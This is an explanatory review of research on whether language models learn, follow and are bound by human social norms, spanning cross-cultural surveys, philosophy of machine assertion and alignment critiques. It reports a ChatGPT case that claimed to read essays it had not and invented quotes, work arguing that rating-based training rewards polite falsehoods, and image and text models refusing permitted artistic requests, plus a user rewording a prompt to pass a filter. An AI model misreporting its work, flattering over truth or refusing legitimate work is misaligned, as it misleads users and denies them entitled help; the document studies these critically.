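A model that predicts American norms well may still fail to predict where other societies differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested this with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each scenario's average rating in each society.

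All four models understated the differences between societies. On average, the spread of their estimates across societies was less than half the spread in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given act. The correlation between their estimates and the survey across societies averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. This is compatible with the good American results, because predicting ratings within one country only requires a model to distinguish worse acts from better ones, not to identify which societies object more to the same act.

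The models did much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in conduct they consider vulgar. If so, a model learns the norms people argue about from their written corrections and complaints, but learns much less about the norms they take for granted. This explanation is provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

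Some of the variation that the models missed is real rather than noise. The survey averages were reliable enough that a perfect predictor would have reached a correlation of about 0.90. In *Same flavours, different taste buds*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026) also predicted 76% of the variation in norms about 19 contentious behaviours in 42 societies, using how much concern a behaviour arouses, what kind of concern it is, and how sensitive each society is to that kind. Everyday behaviour such as talking may be harder to predict.

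The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies, but most of this pattern, and for some models all of it, disappeared once the researchers allowed for how unusual a society's ratings were and how widely they varied between scenarios. The smaller errors therefore don't show that the models simply have better information about rich countries. Prompting in the local language helped modestly, but none of the four models captured the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

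When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth model, the United States ranked second. But these answers were not especially close to what Americans in the survey said. The models seem to default to their own estimate of American norms, which may not suit Americans or people elsewhere.

About 70% of the survey's respondents were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. This probably doesn't explain the weak results, because GPT-5 did little better when the researchers asked it specifically about university students.

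### What people do about a breach

On Bicchieri's definition, people who follow a norm may expect sanctions for breaking it, so a model that has learned the norm should be able to predict how others will react when someone breaks it. Rai, Kuang and colleagues, including Bicchieri, tested this in *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) with 450 scenarios drawn from Reddit in which somebody breaks a norm. They asked 871 people how family and close friends, acquaintances, and strangers would and should respond.

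Doing nothing made up 22% of the responses people expected from family and close friends, 38% from acquaintances and 60% from strangers. Rai and colleagues explain that strangers often lack the standing to intervene, so a stranger who confronted the offender might also be breaking a norm.

Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted more punishment than people did. They chose gossip and verbal confrontation too often. When the researchers asked what observers *should* do, the models tended to switch from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. However, the larger commercial models moved towards inaction when the observers were strangers. Similarly, all four models tested by Eriksson and colleagues rated acts as less acceptable, on average, than survey respondents had.

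A model can therefore be right that a norm exists and wrong about how people act on it. If a user asks what to do about a colleague who took credit for her work, such a model may advise a confrontation that her coworkers would find excessive. The human judgements in this comparison warrant some caution, because raters agreed only moderately and some scenarios had as few as three raters. A person may also have good reason to confront someone when most people would not.

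### From predicting a norm to using it

A model may correctly predict that people disapprove of an act and still do it. For example, it may rate reckless medical advice as highly inappropriate in a survey but give that advice to a patient. The survey question and the patient's question are different prompts, and training may have affected the model's answers to them differently.

Multiple-choice tests can't show whether a model will mention a relevant norm in its own answers. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models*, wrote 12,383 questions about norms based on the American school curriculum, and earlier models did hardly better than chance on them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, report that a model with only 4 billion parameters now gets 94% of the social studies questions right. But when the same model wrote free answers to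 483 questions with a cultural aspect, only 52% of its answers mentioned a relevant norm. The two sets test different norms, so the gap is only suggestive.

Zhang and colleagues try to narrow such gaps by training one model, the norm generator, to state which norms apply. They pass these norms to a second model, left unchanged, which writes the answer. In their example, a user asks about sunscreen, and a stated norm about dress leads the second model to add advice on clothing. The training examples came from 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions. For many of these norms, they gave the generator one scene in which nobody had yet acted, one in which somebody followed the norm and one in which somebody broke it. They trained it to produce the same norm each time, which discourages it from treating whatever people do in a scene as the norm.

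The researchers score the final answers with two measures, both of which depend on a list of reference norms for each question:

- *Coverage* is the share of answers that contain at least one claim matching the reference norms.
- *Faithfulness* is the fraction of an answer's claims about norms that match the reference norms, averaged over all answers.

If an answer makes four claims about norms and one matches the reference norm, it gets full marks for coverage but 25% for faithfulness. Long answers that list many customs will therefore tend to score well on coverage and badly on faithfulness. Neither score measures whether the reference norm is accurate, and a true claim that is missing from the reference list counts against the answer. An answer could also get full marks on both while describing a custom in terms that would insult the people who follow it.

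The norm generator raised the small model's coverage on the 483 questions from 52% to 77%, and its faithfulness from 32% to 53%, as scored by another language model. Two people also scored answers to 50 of the questions, and they put coverage at 51% without help and 73% with the trained generator. An untrained generator that had seen only a few examples reached 75%. Stating the norms first clearly helped, but the benefit of the special training is less certain.

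Some tests require a model to act on a norm that nobody has stated. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can use norms to work out which object a speaker means during tasks such as cleaning and serving. Someone who asks for a cup at dinner, for example, presumably wants a clean one. Even the strongest models tested had difficulty doing this consistently. Aarhus University's *Naturalistic Measure of Social Norms Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing how people and models say, in their own words, they would resolve a social dilemma, which is also closer to ordinary use than choosing from a list of options.

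### Norms for people and norms for an AI

All these tests use human judgements of human conduct as the standard of success. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work covers norms between humans and leaves out what people expect of an AI talking to them. They classify norms by, among other things, where they apply, whether they concern behaviour, belief or language, how people enforce them, and whether they govern dealings between humans, between a human and an AI, or both. For example, a norm about arriving on time for a party applies only to humans, while a Canadian norm against bringing up someone's wealth or relationships uninvited can also apply to a chatbot.

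A chatbot can encourage a user to break a norm that holds among people, such as by recommending an unsuitable gift, or it can break a conversational norm itself, such as by being too familiar. To detect both problems, Cheng and colleagues write 40 prompts for each norm in a collection. The prompts vary what the user wants, how the situation involves the norm and whether the user names the country. The model under test answers each prompt, a second model picks out the norms that apply, and a language model then checks whether the answer violates them.

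In a trial of three models, now some generations old, Gemini 2 Flash violated norms in roughly a fifth of cases, GPT-4o in 11% to 15%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 4% to 7%. Naming the country reduced Gemini's violations of norms between humans from 22% to 16% but raised Claude's from 4% to 7%. All three models did better on norms from countries such as the United States and Sweden than on norms from China or South Korea.

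Cheng and colleagues call the trial a demonstration, and human experts have not yet checked the automated judgements. That check matters because Strimling and colleagues found that models share errors. A model acting as judge that underrates the differences between cultures would miss violations where the tested model is weakest. The collection of norms also came from earlier work on interactions between humans, so it contained few examples of what people expect specifically of an AI.

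Studies that asked people about both humans and machines have found similar but not identical judgements. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other has no say. Participants rated how appropriate each division would be if a human made it and if a language model made it. They considered the same division the most appropriate in both cases, but rated the language model's choices lower overall. A model trained only on ratings of human players could therefore choose the division people consider most appropriate and still overestimate how appropriate they would find its choice.

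## Whether a norm can apply to a system that cannot be held to account

Predicting people's judgements of appropriateness, however well, doesn't settle the authority claim. Suppose a customer writes to a shoe shop to ask whether she can return boots she bought in a sale. An employee replies, "Yes, you have 60 days to return them for a full refund," but the shop never refunds sale items. A second customer asks the shop's chatbot the same question and gets the same sentence. Both customers buy other boots, try to return the first pair a month later, and lose their money.

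The employee broke a norm, perhaps innocently, when she told a customer something false that she could have checked. The customer may complain, the manager may reprimand her, and her colleagues may start double-checking what she says. It is much less clear whether the chatbot broke the same norm or only malfunctioned.

### Bound by norms, or only conforming to them

In *AI Chatbots Don’t Care About Your Social Norms*, the philosopher of AI Browning and the machine-learning researcher LeCun argued for the second view, when Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard had only just begun to chat with users. They observe that much human talk follows loose scripts governed by social norms, such as ordering in a restaurant. People enforce the norms by avoiding offenders, gossiping about them and demanding apologies. Children learn to feel anger, disgust and shame at the right moments. Because one lie calls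 a person's whole character into question, every speaker has a reputation to lose. Chatbots only predict how a conversation will go, so they end up "loosely conforming to our norms, but they are not bound by them".

Part of this argument rested on how chatbots behaved at the time. A slightly different prompt could set off a conspiracy theory or a racist tirade, and a chatbot might apologise for a correct answer if the user said it was wrong. Browning and LeCun also hold that chatbots want nothing from a conversation, feel no shame and have no reputation to defend, and these claims don't depend on how well chatbots perform.

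The behavioural part is weaker now. Recent models estimate what Americans find appropriate better than nearly all individual Americans do, so they are hardly oblivious to social norms. Their judgments about what a speaker may say also seem fairly similar to people's. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested this with Moore's paradox, which concerns sentences like "It's raining, but I don't believe it" that could be true but sound absurd as assertions. The researchers worked out what a fictional speaker called Robin could say under four rules, and compared the results with the models' answers about her. Most models treated Robin as someone who may assert only what she believes, except when she is reading aloud, teasing or misspeaking. But the test concerns Robin's speech, and a model may not meet the same standard in its own answers.

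*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) discusses a bad failure from 2025. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised pieces it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it said it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. Its later apology contained more falsehoods. Models have changed a good deal since then, so this example may not be typical of current ones.

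A chatbot's unreliability is not good evidence that norms don't bind it. An employee who regularly lies to customers is still bound by the norm against lying, which is why the customers resent the lies. Browning and LeCun's examples gave users a reason not to trust chatbots. Better performance weakens that reason, but it does not show that chatbots are accountable to anyone.

Whether AI systems can care about anything is still in dispute. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current systems lack genuine agency because they work within objectives that people have programmed and lack critical self-reflection, but don't rule out agency in future systems. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that systems like ChatGPT are already full linguistic and cognitive agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. If they are right, a chatbot might have something to lose. *Asymmetric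 Communication* (2026) describes a similar division over moral agency. Some philosophers think a sufficiently complex system could in principle have it, while others hold that current systems lack consciousness, or can't act *for* reasons rather than merely in line with them.

Not caring doesn't by itself exempt a speaker from a norm. Even if the employee is working her last day, dislikes the customers and feels no shame, she has still broken the norm, and other people can still make her worse off, for instance by telling her next employer. So Browning and LeCun's argument is more plausible if it is about whether anyone can sanction the speaker, rather than whether she cares.

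### What puts a norm in force

Philosophers have examined this question most closely for assertion, which means saying that something is so in a way that makes the speaker answerable for its truth. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) distinguishes norms about when a person may assert something from norms about what she commits herself to by asserting it. Philosophers disagree about the first kind. Before a shop employee may tell a customer that a pair of boots is returnable, some require that it be true, and others that she believe it, have good evidence for it, or know it. Under the second kind, once she has said it, she should defend it if the customer doubts it and withdraw it if she turns out to be wrong.

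Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, compares two accounts of what a speaker takes on by asserting something. In the first, associated with C. S. Peirce, she makes herself liable if the statement is false. In the second, associated with Brandom, she owes responses to people who challenge it. Shapiro finds Brandom's version easier to defend. It is also more favourable to chatbots, which can respond to a challenge much more easily than they can suffer a penalty.

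Many philosophers hold that an utterance counts as an assertion only if the norms of assertion are *in force* for the speaker. The philosopher Peter Pagin compares this with chess, which nobody can play unless its rules are in force. A cat that knocks a bishop sideways across the board hasn't broken a rule, even though no player may move the piece that way. On some accounts, the norms of assertion are in force only for a speaker who understands them or intends to be committed to them.

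Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, propose a different test. To assert anything, a system must first produce sentences whose function is to describe how things are. A base model fails here, since its sentences only have the function of being plausible continuations, but a model that developers have trained for correctness may pass. The agents it deals with must also be able to sanction it. Williams and Bayne set out what this involves:

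- other people keep track of how credible the speaker is;
- the speaker is sensitive to their doing so;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

The employee meets all three conditions. Customers can also learn that the chatbot is unreliable, and Butlin and Viebahn allow that training on human ratings may make some chatbots sensitive to people's assessments. But they see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. They suggest that a chatbot would probably have to be conscious, or care about some aspect of itself or its surroundings, for the loss to be bad for it.

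An argument for this condition uses an imaginary thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and it responds to their reports, but it seems absurd to say that they are punishing it or that it asserts the room is at 19 degrees.

The thermometer example is persuasive, but if Butlin and Viebahn are right, whether the chatbot asserted anything to the customer depends on whether it is conscious or cares about something, which she can't find out from the conversation. Chess programs are also a problem for anyone who thinks *all* norms need sanctions, because people call the programs' moves legal or illegal even though the programs seem to have nothing to lose. Butlin and Viebahn can answer that assertion is a social practice in which people keep each other honest by penalizing dishonesty, whereas the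 rules of chess mainly define the moves. That seems fair, but it leaves open that a machine might be subject to some norms and not to others.

### Make-believe and toddlers

Williams and Bayne give more weight to the idea that chatbots can make assertions. A chatbot's answers are useful largely because they are often true. A chatbot also appears to switch between informing, asking, warning and telling stories, and people who complain that it invents facts assume that it presented its inventions as facts. Unlike a talking clock, it can defend, explain and retract its statements.

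One way to explain all this without saying that chatbots assert things is to treat the conversation as make-believe. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful within a game of pretence, much as a cardboard box can be a fire engine. Players can still learn about the real world from such a game. On this view, the employee told her customer about a 60-day refund, while the chatbot did so only in a fiction. Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots like calculators and misses a real difference between them. The refund case raises another difficulty, because the second customer didn't think she was playing a game, and the shop offered her the chatbot as a source of information about its rules.

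Williams and Bayne prefer to say that chatbots *proto-assert*, and compare them with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She may not fully understand the word, keep track of what her listener knows, or worry about her credibility, but she is doing something close to what her older brother does when he says they went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots have some of the same abilities in part. In two Llama models, researchers found a pattern of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true, and shifting it could make the models treat false statements as true. Williams and Bayne take this as a sign of something at least somewhat like belief. The thermometer has hardly any of these features, but they suspect people would be less confident in denying that it proto-asserts if engineers gave it the ability to explain and defend its readings and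 to switch between asserting and joking.

Some philosophers reply that speech acts don't come in degrees, and that a person either made a bet or didn't. Even if assertion does come in degrees, the customer still needs to know whether anybody has to stand by the sentence about her boots, and calling it a partial assertion doesn't help her much. When a toddler gets something wrong, an adult is usually there to correct it, and adults correct her partly so that she will one day answer for what she says. The comparison with toddlers therefore explains less about who is answerable for a chatbot's answer than about why that answer resembles an assertion.

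### Learning from a chatbot without taking its word

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that today's models can't assert at all, at least in a strict sense. He reserves "assertion" for the way people pass on knowledge by giving their word in a joint inquiry. The argument runs as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker must have *discursive respect*, a disposition to give the listener's goal its proper weight in deciding what to say, and to act accordingly.
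2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way the best human examples do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models can't assert.

Almotahari defends the claim about language models by considering what people owe them. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, someone who receives respect and doesn't return it is freeloading. A man who asks a lost stranger at a station whether she needs help, then walks off once she says yes, has treated her badly. If he closes a browser tab while a chatbot is halfway through an answer, he doesn't owe it an explanation or an apology. But if the chatbot had discursive respect for him, he would owe it respect in return, so Almotahari concludes that it has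 none.

A listener can still learn from a system that cannot be held to account. Almotahari suggests that it may pass on knowledge as a reliable clock does, or as animals do with their signals. If the shop's chatbot is nearly always right about refunds, customers can learn the rules from it without taking its word for them. Its false answer about the boots then misleads customers, as a clock showing the wrong time would, but does not breach their trust.

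Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who defend machine assertion, give an example close to the refund case. If an airport employee's announcement over a loudspeaker is an assertion, they ask, why isn't the same announcement an assertion when a computer makes it? It has the same function, and passengers seem to learn from it in the same way. Almotahari denies that they learn in the same way. In the best human cases, listeners rely on a speaker's concern to get things right for them, and finding out that she had no such concern would undermine their reason to believe her. They might still believe her if they had independent evidence that she was reliable, but they would then be relying on her more as they rely on a clock.

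The weakest step in the argument is the one from what people owe chatbots to what chatbots can do. Perhaps closing the tab is harmless because a chatbot's only goal is to serve the user, and a user who has heard enough hasn't frustrated that goal. Almotahari allows that respect needn't be mutual when one party is a young child or a pet, because the other party acts as a caretaker. A helper with great abilities and no needs might be another exception. He would probably answer that people owe fair treatment only to something they can harm. Disrespect can make a person feel small, and he thinks current models can't suffer in this way. Like Butlin and Viebahn, he therefore makes assertion depend on vulnerability.

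Some people told Almotahari that they feel pressure to be polite to chatbots. He compares them to players who dislike hurting a dog in a video game even though they know it isn't real.

### Going through the norms one at a time

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, proposed asking of each candidate norm of assertion whether a machine could follow it. They predicted that existing theories would prove too closely tied to human speakers, and that philosophers could find a more general notion of assertion that fits machines. They didn't carry out the project, partly because one of them doubts that assertion is a real category. Williams and Bayne think the project is unlikely to succeed, since someone would have to produce the more general theory and then show that it was better than the existing ones.

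The table applies the rules that Cappelen and Dever list to the refund case, assuming that the employee made an honest mistake.

| A speaker may say it only if | The employee | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| it is true | fails | fails, whatever produced the sentence |
| she has warrant for it | depends on what she had read or been told | depends on whether a source document can count as the *chatbot's* warrant |
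| she knows it | fails, because nobody can know a falsehood | fails for the same reason |
| she believes she knows it | passes | passes only if it has beliefs about its own knowledge |
| she rationally believes she knows it | passes if she had good reasons | needs both the belief and good reasons for it |

The first and third rows are the same whether or not the chatbot has a mind, because the statement was false. The other rows depend on what goes on inside the chatbot, which is disputed.

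Cappelen and Dever also quote the philosopher John MacFarlane's rule that someone who asserts something commits herself to withdrawing it if it is shown to be untrue. Once the employee reads the policy, she can call the customer back and correct herself. If the customer shows the chatbot the policy, it may withdraw the answer in that conversation but give the next customer the same wrong answer, unless somebody changes the system or the information it draws on.

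Even a perfect score in such a table wouldn't show that the chatbot follows any of these norms, since a dosage table can be accurate without following a norm. Cappelen and Dever recognise that their project needs an account of what following a norm involves, but they leave that question open too.

### Are training penalties sanctions?

Developers can reply to Butlin and Viebahn that they sanction models all the time. If raters mark the refund answer as bad, training makes the model less likely to give it again. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes machines that comply with norms because people sanction machines as well as one another. This reply has some merit, since small children also learn many norms from other people's reactions before they understand the reasons for them.

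Whether a training penalty is a sanction depends first on whether a sanction has to be bad for the offender. A reprimand makes an employee uncomfortable and perhaps reduces her bonus. Training changes the numbers inside a model so that it behaves differently, which looks more like recalibrating a thermometer than reprimanding an employee. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares training on human feedback to conditioning a mouse in a maze, but this may overstate the similarity, because the mouse wants the food and it is doubtful that a model wants a high reward score in any similar sense.

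Training may also penalise the wrong thing. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human ratings rewards courtesy to users, whether or not the answer is true. A rater who doesn't know the shop's policy might well prefer a friendly but false "Yes, you have 60 days" to "I'd have to check", and training would then reward the false answer. Customers also sometimes reward a cheerful employee who is wrong, but an employee can understand that a customer's thanks don't make her answer correct.

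Even well-aimed penalties may not amount to a norm. In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue that a norm such as the one against fraud excludes the offender's gain as a reason for breaking it. A reward, they argue, can represent the norm only as a penalty that a large enough gain outweighs.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines a sanction, without mentioning costs, as information from other people that makes a previously likely action less likely than an alternative. It argues that sanctions differ fundamentally from the reward signals used in training, partly because a sanction also informs bystanders, who can learn a norm by watching someone else get into trouble.

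By that definition, the best candidate for a sanction on the chatbot is a customer's complaint during the conversation. "That's wrong, your website says no refunds on sale items" becomes part of the text from which the model continues, and probably makes it less likely to repeat the mistake. The people a chatbot talks to could then sanction it, even if nothing is bad for it. But they could also sanction other devices that respond to complaints, a result the thermometer example was meant to rule out. If a sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it, as in ordinary usage, training penalties are not sanctions unless models have interests.

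### Is the company the real speaker?

The shop does have interests, so perhaps the shop made the assertion and the chatbot only delivered it. Philosophers call this *proxy assertion*. Williams and Bayne trace the idea to the philosopher Philip Nickel, who imagines a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the father is responsible for what she says.

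Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no one in the father's position, because nobody at the developer decided on the answer or even saw it. The idea works better for a police department that uses a program to issue traffic fines and endorses all of them. The shoe shop is arguably similar, if it has decided to stand by its chatbot's answers.

Butlin and Viebahn have another objection, which applies even then. Some proxies read out a script, and the words are then the principal's own. Others, such as spokespeople, work out for themselves what the principal would say. They make their own assertions about the principal's position, and other people can sanction them for getting it wrong. The chatbot would have been reading a script if it had copied out the returns policy, but the policy contains no 60-day refund for sale items, so the chatbot had no script for that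 statement. If it is more like a spokesperson, it must meet the conditions for assertion itself. The proxy account is therefore weakest for the sentence that misled the customer.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* raises a related worry that no one may be responsible for what learning systems produce, because people have less control over it. But the shop didn't control what the employee said either, and her customer still expects the shop to take responsibility for it. By putting a chatbot on its website to answer questions about refunds, the shop invited customers to rely on the answers. The shop also meets Butlin and Viebahn's conditions for being open to sanction, at least through the people who run it. Customers judge its credibility, it pays attention to their judgements, and a bad reputation costs it money. Whether it must also pay compensation is a legal question.

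However, being answerable for a sentence is different from having asserted it. The employee ought to have checked before she spoke, whereas the shop ought to have tested its chatbot, monitored the answers and corrected the false ones. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) treats answerability and keeping appropriate logs as norms that designers might formally specify for artificial agents. A log could help the shop find out where the "60 days" came from and which other customers got the same answer, but somebody at the shop would still have to contact them.

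### Can a norm apply to a sentence that nobody asserted?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Gottlob Frege and C. S. Peirce both separated what a sentence expresses from what a speaker does with it. Someone who says "If sale items are returnable, you have 60 days" hasn't asserted that sale items are returnable. The words "sale items are returnable" still have a meaning, and they are false at a shop that doesn't accept returns of sale items.

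Stone and Stojnić similarly argue that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings, and so can be true or false, even if the chatbot has no mind or intentions and performs no speech act. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, disagree because they think literal meaning requires a kind of intention that language models can't plausibly have. If they are right, the chatbot's sentence about the boots was neither true nor false. They could still explain the customer's loss by saying that she read a meaning into the sentence. But the shop would need another way to describe what was wrong with it, and "false" seems the natural description.

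If the sentence can be false, people can set rules for it without settling whether the chatbot asserted it. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes a rule for high-stakes subjects. A system may state or deny something flatly only if it can present grounds that an auditor can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined". In the shop's case, the chatbot would have to produce the relevant clause of the current returns policy. No clause gives 60 days for sale items, so a working check would have blocked the sentence. The rule doesn't depend on whether the chatbot feels shame or has a reputation to lose.

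Such a rule can't give the chatbot obligations. A misprinted timetable is incorrect, but it hasn't wronged the passenger who misses her train. The employee, who also said something incorrect, owes her customer an apology. Even if the chatbot owes nothing, the customer it misinformed can reject its sentence as false and ask the shop for a correction and a refund, without first finding out whether the program asserted anything.

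## Whether human standards are the right measure for machine text

A customer who rejects a chatbot's sentence about her boots as false is applying a standard people also apply to each other. Few would say that truth is the wrong standard for a statement about refunds. The suitability claim is harder to defend for tact, decency or good style, because these depend on who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion, and a general-purpose chatbot talks to a huge number of people about almost anything. Critics dispute the claim on several grounds and want quite different replacements for the current standards.

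### A structure laid over statistics

Hristova, Magee and Soldatic (2024), in *The problem of alignment*, describe alignment as laying a normative structure over a statistical model. They point out that what the training text makes likely can conflict with what people accept. When early chatbots made racist remarks, they were reproducing patterns in their training text, but people saw the remarks as a malfunction. Developers then used human ratings to correct the probabilities. Hristova and colleagues object that this correction, like the original problem, is statistical, since it only replaces some probabilities with others.

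They draw on Soviet research of the 1950s, much of it connected with a school of linguists and mathematicians founded in Moscow in 1956. The school wanted machines that could translate, take dictation and transmit speech efficiently, so its members needed to know which sounds and words were likely to follow which. Mark Dolukhanov, who applied statistics to telecommunications, proposed using the frequencies of sounds to recover messages from a noisy line. He thought the structure of a language limits which combinations can occur, and that researchers can discover this structure by counting them.

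The linguist Lev Zinder distinguished two reasons why one word makes another likely. Russian words must agree in gender, case and number, so grammar makes some sequences much more probable than others. "Red flag" and "starry night" are probable because of what the words mean, which is much harder to work out from rules. These researchers treated probabilities as evidence of a structure that speakers and listeners already shared. Hristova and colleagues accept that a language model also learns a structure, but only one that helps it predict text and that may have little to do with the one people rely on.

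They therefore ask where an outside standard could come from. If a model can represent all language as numerical weights, including every statement of human values, it is unclear what anyone could use to correct those numbers from outside. They also ask whether an outside standard would have to be converted into numbers before it could regulate a model. The conversion of ratings into scores suggests that it would.

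The Soviet work suggests an answer, because Dolukhanov's theory included a receiver whose implicit understanding makes a message intelligible. A chatbot's readers are outside the model in much the same way. They may know that the shop doesn't refund sale items, or feel that an answer is condescending, whatever score it received. A score can misrepresent their judgement only because that judgement exists apart from the score. The worry about numbers therefore counts mainly against the learning claim, since a norm can be right for machine text even if a score captures it badly. Readers' standards may themselves change as they read more machine text, but that is a separate difficulty.

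### What ChatGPT did to *Ulysses*

Hristova and colleagues also tried to find out what ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, treats as abnormal language. They gave it the opening of James Joyce's experimental novel *Ulysses*. Joyce's even stranger *Finnegans Wake* didn't work, because ChatGPT recognised it too easily. They asked ChatGPT to "redact" the passage according to "the rules of textual output originally assigned to you", and then list its changes. They repeated both requests on each new version until ChatGPT found nothing more to change or began to repeat itself.

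In the first round, ChatGPT removed names and quotations as "sensitive information". Buck Mulligan became Person A, then Entity A, Entity, Being, and finally a placeholder. Later rounds did the same to objects and actions, although no identifying details remained. The table compares some of Joyce's phrases with the last version.

| Joyce | ChatGPT's last version |
|---|---|
| "came from the stairhead" | "emanated from a location" |
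| a bowl of lather with a mirror and a razor | "an element containing two sub-elements" |
| "A yellow dressing gown" | "An article of clothing" |
| "held the bowl aloft and intoned" | "elevated an element and created a sound" |

The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the last version more creative, so that it would read like literary fiction. It produced a pirate story about a Captain Thorn, followed by fantasy, sorcery and ghost stories. (The fantasy and sorcery versions printed in the paper are word for word the same.)

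Hristova and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT kept the basic outline of who did what and dropped nearly everything specific. They compare this with a speech disorder described by the linguist Roman Jakobson, in which patients lose specific words and fall back on general ones such as "thing". They argue that developers' idea of alignment is too simple, though they don't call alignment itself misguided. They liken this simple idea to the one behind early medical attempts to normalise people considered deviant.

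The main weakness of the test is the word "redact", which can mean "edit" but in everyday English usually means removing confidential material from a document. A court clerk given the same instruction would probably also have replaced Buck Mulligan with Person A. Hristova and colleagues deliberately left the word unexplained to imitate casual use. But if ChatGPT took it in the clerk's sense, it applied a human norm for legal documents to a novel. A sensible clerk, however, would have stopped after the first round and asked what else to remove.

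The test also used a single passage and a model that OpenAI has since replaced several times, so it shows little about current models. Newer studies use ordinary writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people who revise their own writing change its meaning much less than models do, and in more varied directions. Models also roughly doubled both positive and negative emotional language, which is nearly the opposite of what happened to *Ulysses*. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal narratives, cites work in which models made texts more formal and greatly reduced the use of the first person, even when asked to correct only the grammar.

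People can restore some of their own style to machine-written text by editing it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited machine-written drafts to fit their own style. The edited texts still resembled one another more than they resembled the participants' unassisted writing, but each was closer to that participant's unassisted writing than to anyone else's.

These studies are better evidence than the Joyce test that models have a house style. Comparing models with people can't by itself show whether alignment or the original training text produced that style. The studies are also weak evidence against applying human norms to models. Someone who asks a human proofreader to fix her grammar expects the proofreader to leave her voice alone. A model that rewrites her voice breaks this human norm of editing, and the obvious remedy is for it to follow the norm more closely.

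### Whose sense of decency

The standards built into a model can also be much narrower than the ones people live by. In *Un-Straightening Generative AI*, Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues (2025) studied this with 13 queer artists in the United States, including poets and painters. The artists had unlimited access for five weeks to GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3, which the researchers had set up in February 2024. They also took part in weekly online workshops, for most of which they prepared slides about their experiences. The researchers logged 778 messages to GPT-4 and 2,092 attempts to generate an image, of which DALL-E 3's moderation system rejected 401.

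Many of the artists' complaints concerned sex and the body. One artist tried to write homoerotic poetry with GPT-4 and said it sounded like a closeted poet from a hundred years ago. When he asked it to be more explicit, it refused. He also gave DALL-E 3 the one-word prompt "intimacy" 24 times. The moderation system blocked five attempts, and none of the resulting images showed a same-sex couple. Another artist couldn't get a proper picture of a female sphinx in the style of the painter Gustave Moreau, and suspected the system was checking the finished images for bare breasts.

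Political language and mood also caused problems. DALL-E 3 rejected "cop" and "police" but accepted "police officer", so an artist who wanted to criticise the police used that term to get round the filter. GPT-4 made a deliberately cold letter warmer. DALL-E 3 added butterflies to a picture of a tornado, and the artist who had requested the picture felt that the program was imposing a hopeful tone.

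Some of the standards were never stated as rules. Several artists found DALL-E 3's pictures too polished and symmetrical. One, a Native American artist, wanted pots like those of Juan Quezada, whose designs are highly asymmetrical. DALL-E 3 kept covering the pots with repeating patterns, even after he asked for no pattern and no repetition. Taylor and colleagues argue that this kind of bias may be harder to contest than a refusal, because a refusal is easier to measure and trace to a particular part of the system.

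The same models were useful for cover letters, emails to clients, computer code and reference pictures, so some of the artists suggested that the developers had built them to be "safe for work", and asked who had decided what that meant.

The study has limits. The artists all lived in cities, and most seemed more interested in testing or breaking the models than in using them for their art. The researchers calculated which words in a prompt made rejection more likely. These included "erotic", "police" and "female", but also "banana" and "robot", while "safe" most favoured acceptance. A single artist entered 713 of the prompts. Taylor and colleagues present this analysis as support for the artists' reports, not as a full audit. OpenAI's current models may behave differently.

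Even if all the complaints are fair, they are mostly objections to the choice of norms. "Safe for work" is a human norm made for the workplace. A nude drawing may be inappropriate on an office wall but ordinary in a life-drawing class. In Bicchieri's terms, the moderation system seems to have applied one population's rule for one type of situation nearly everywhere. The artists based their objections on other human norms, such as the norm that a love poem shouldn't treat its subjects as shameful.

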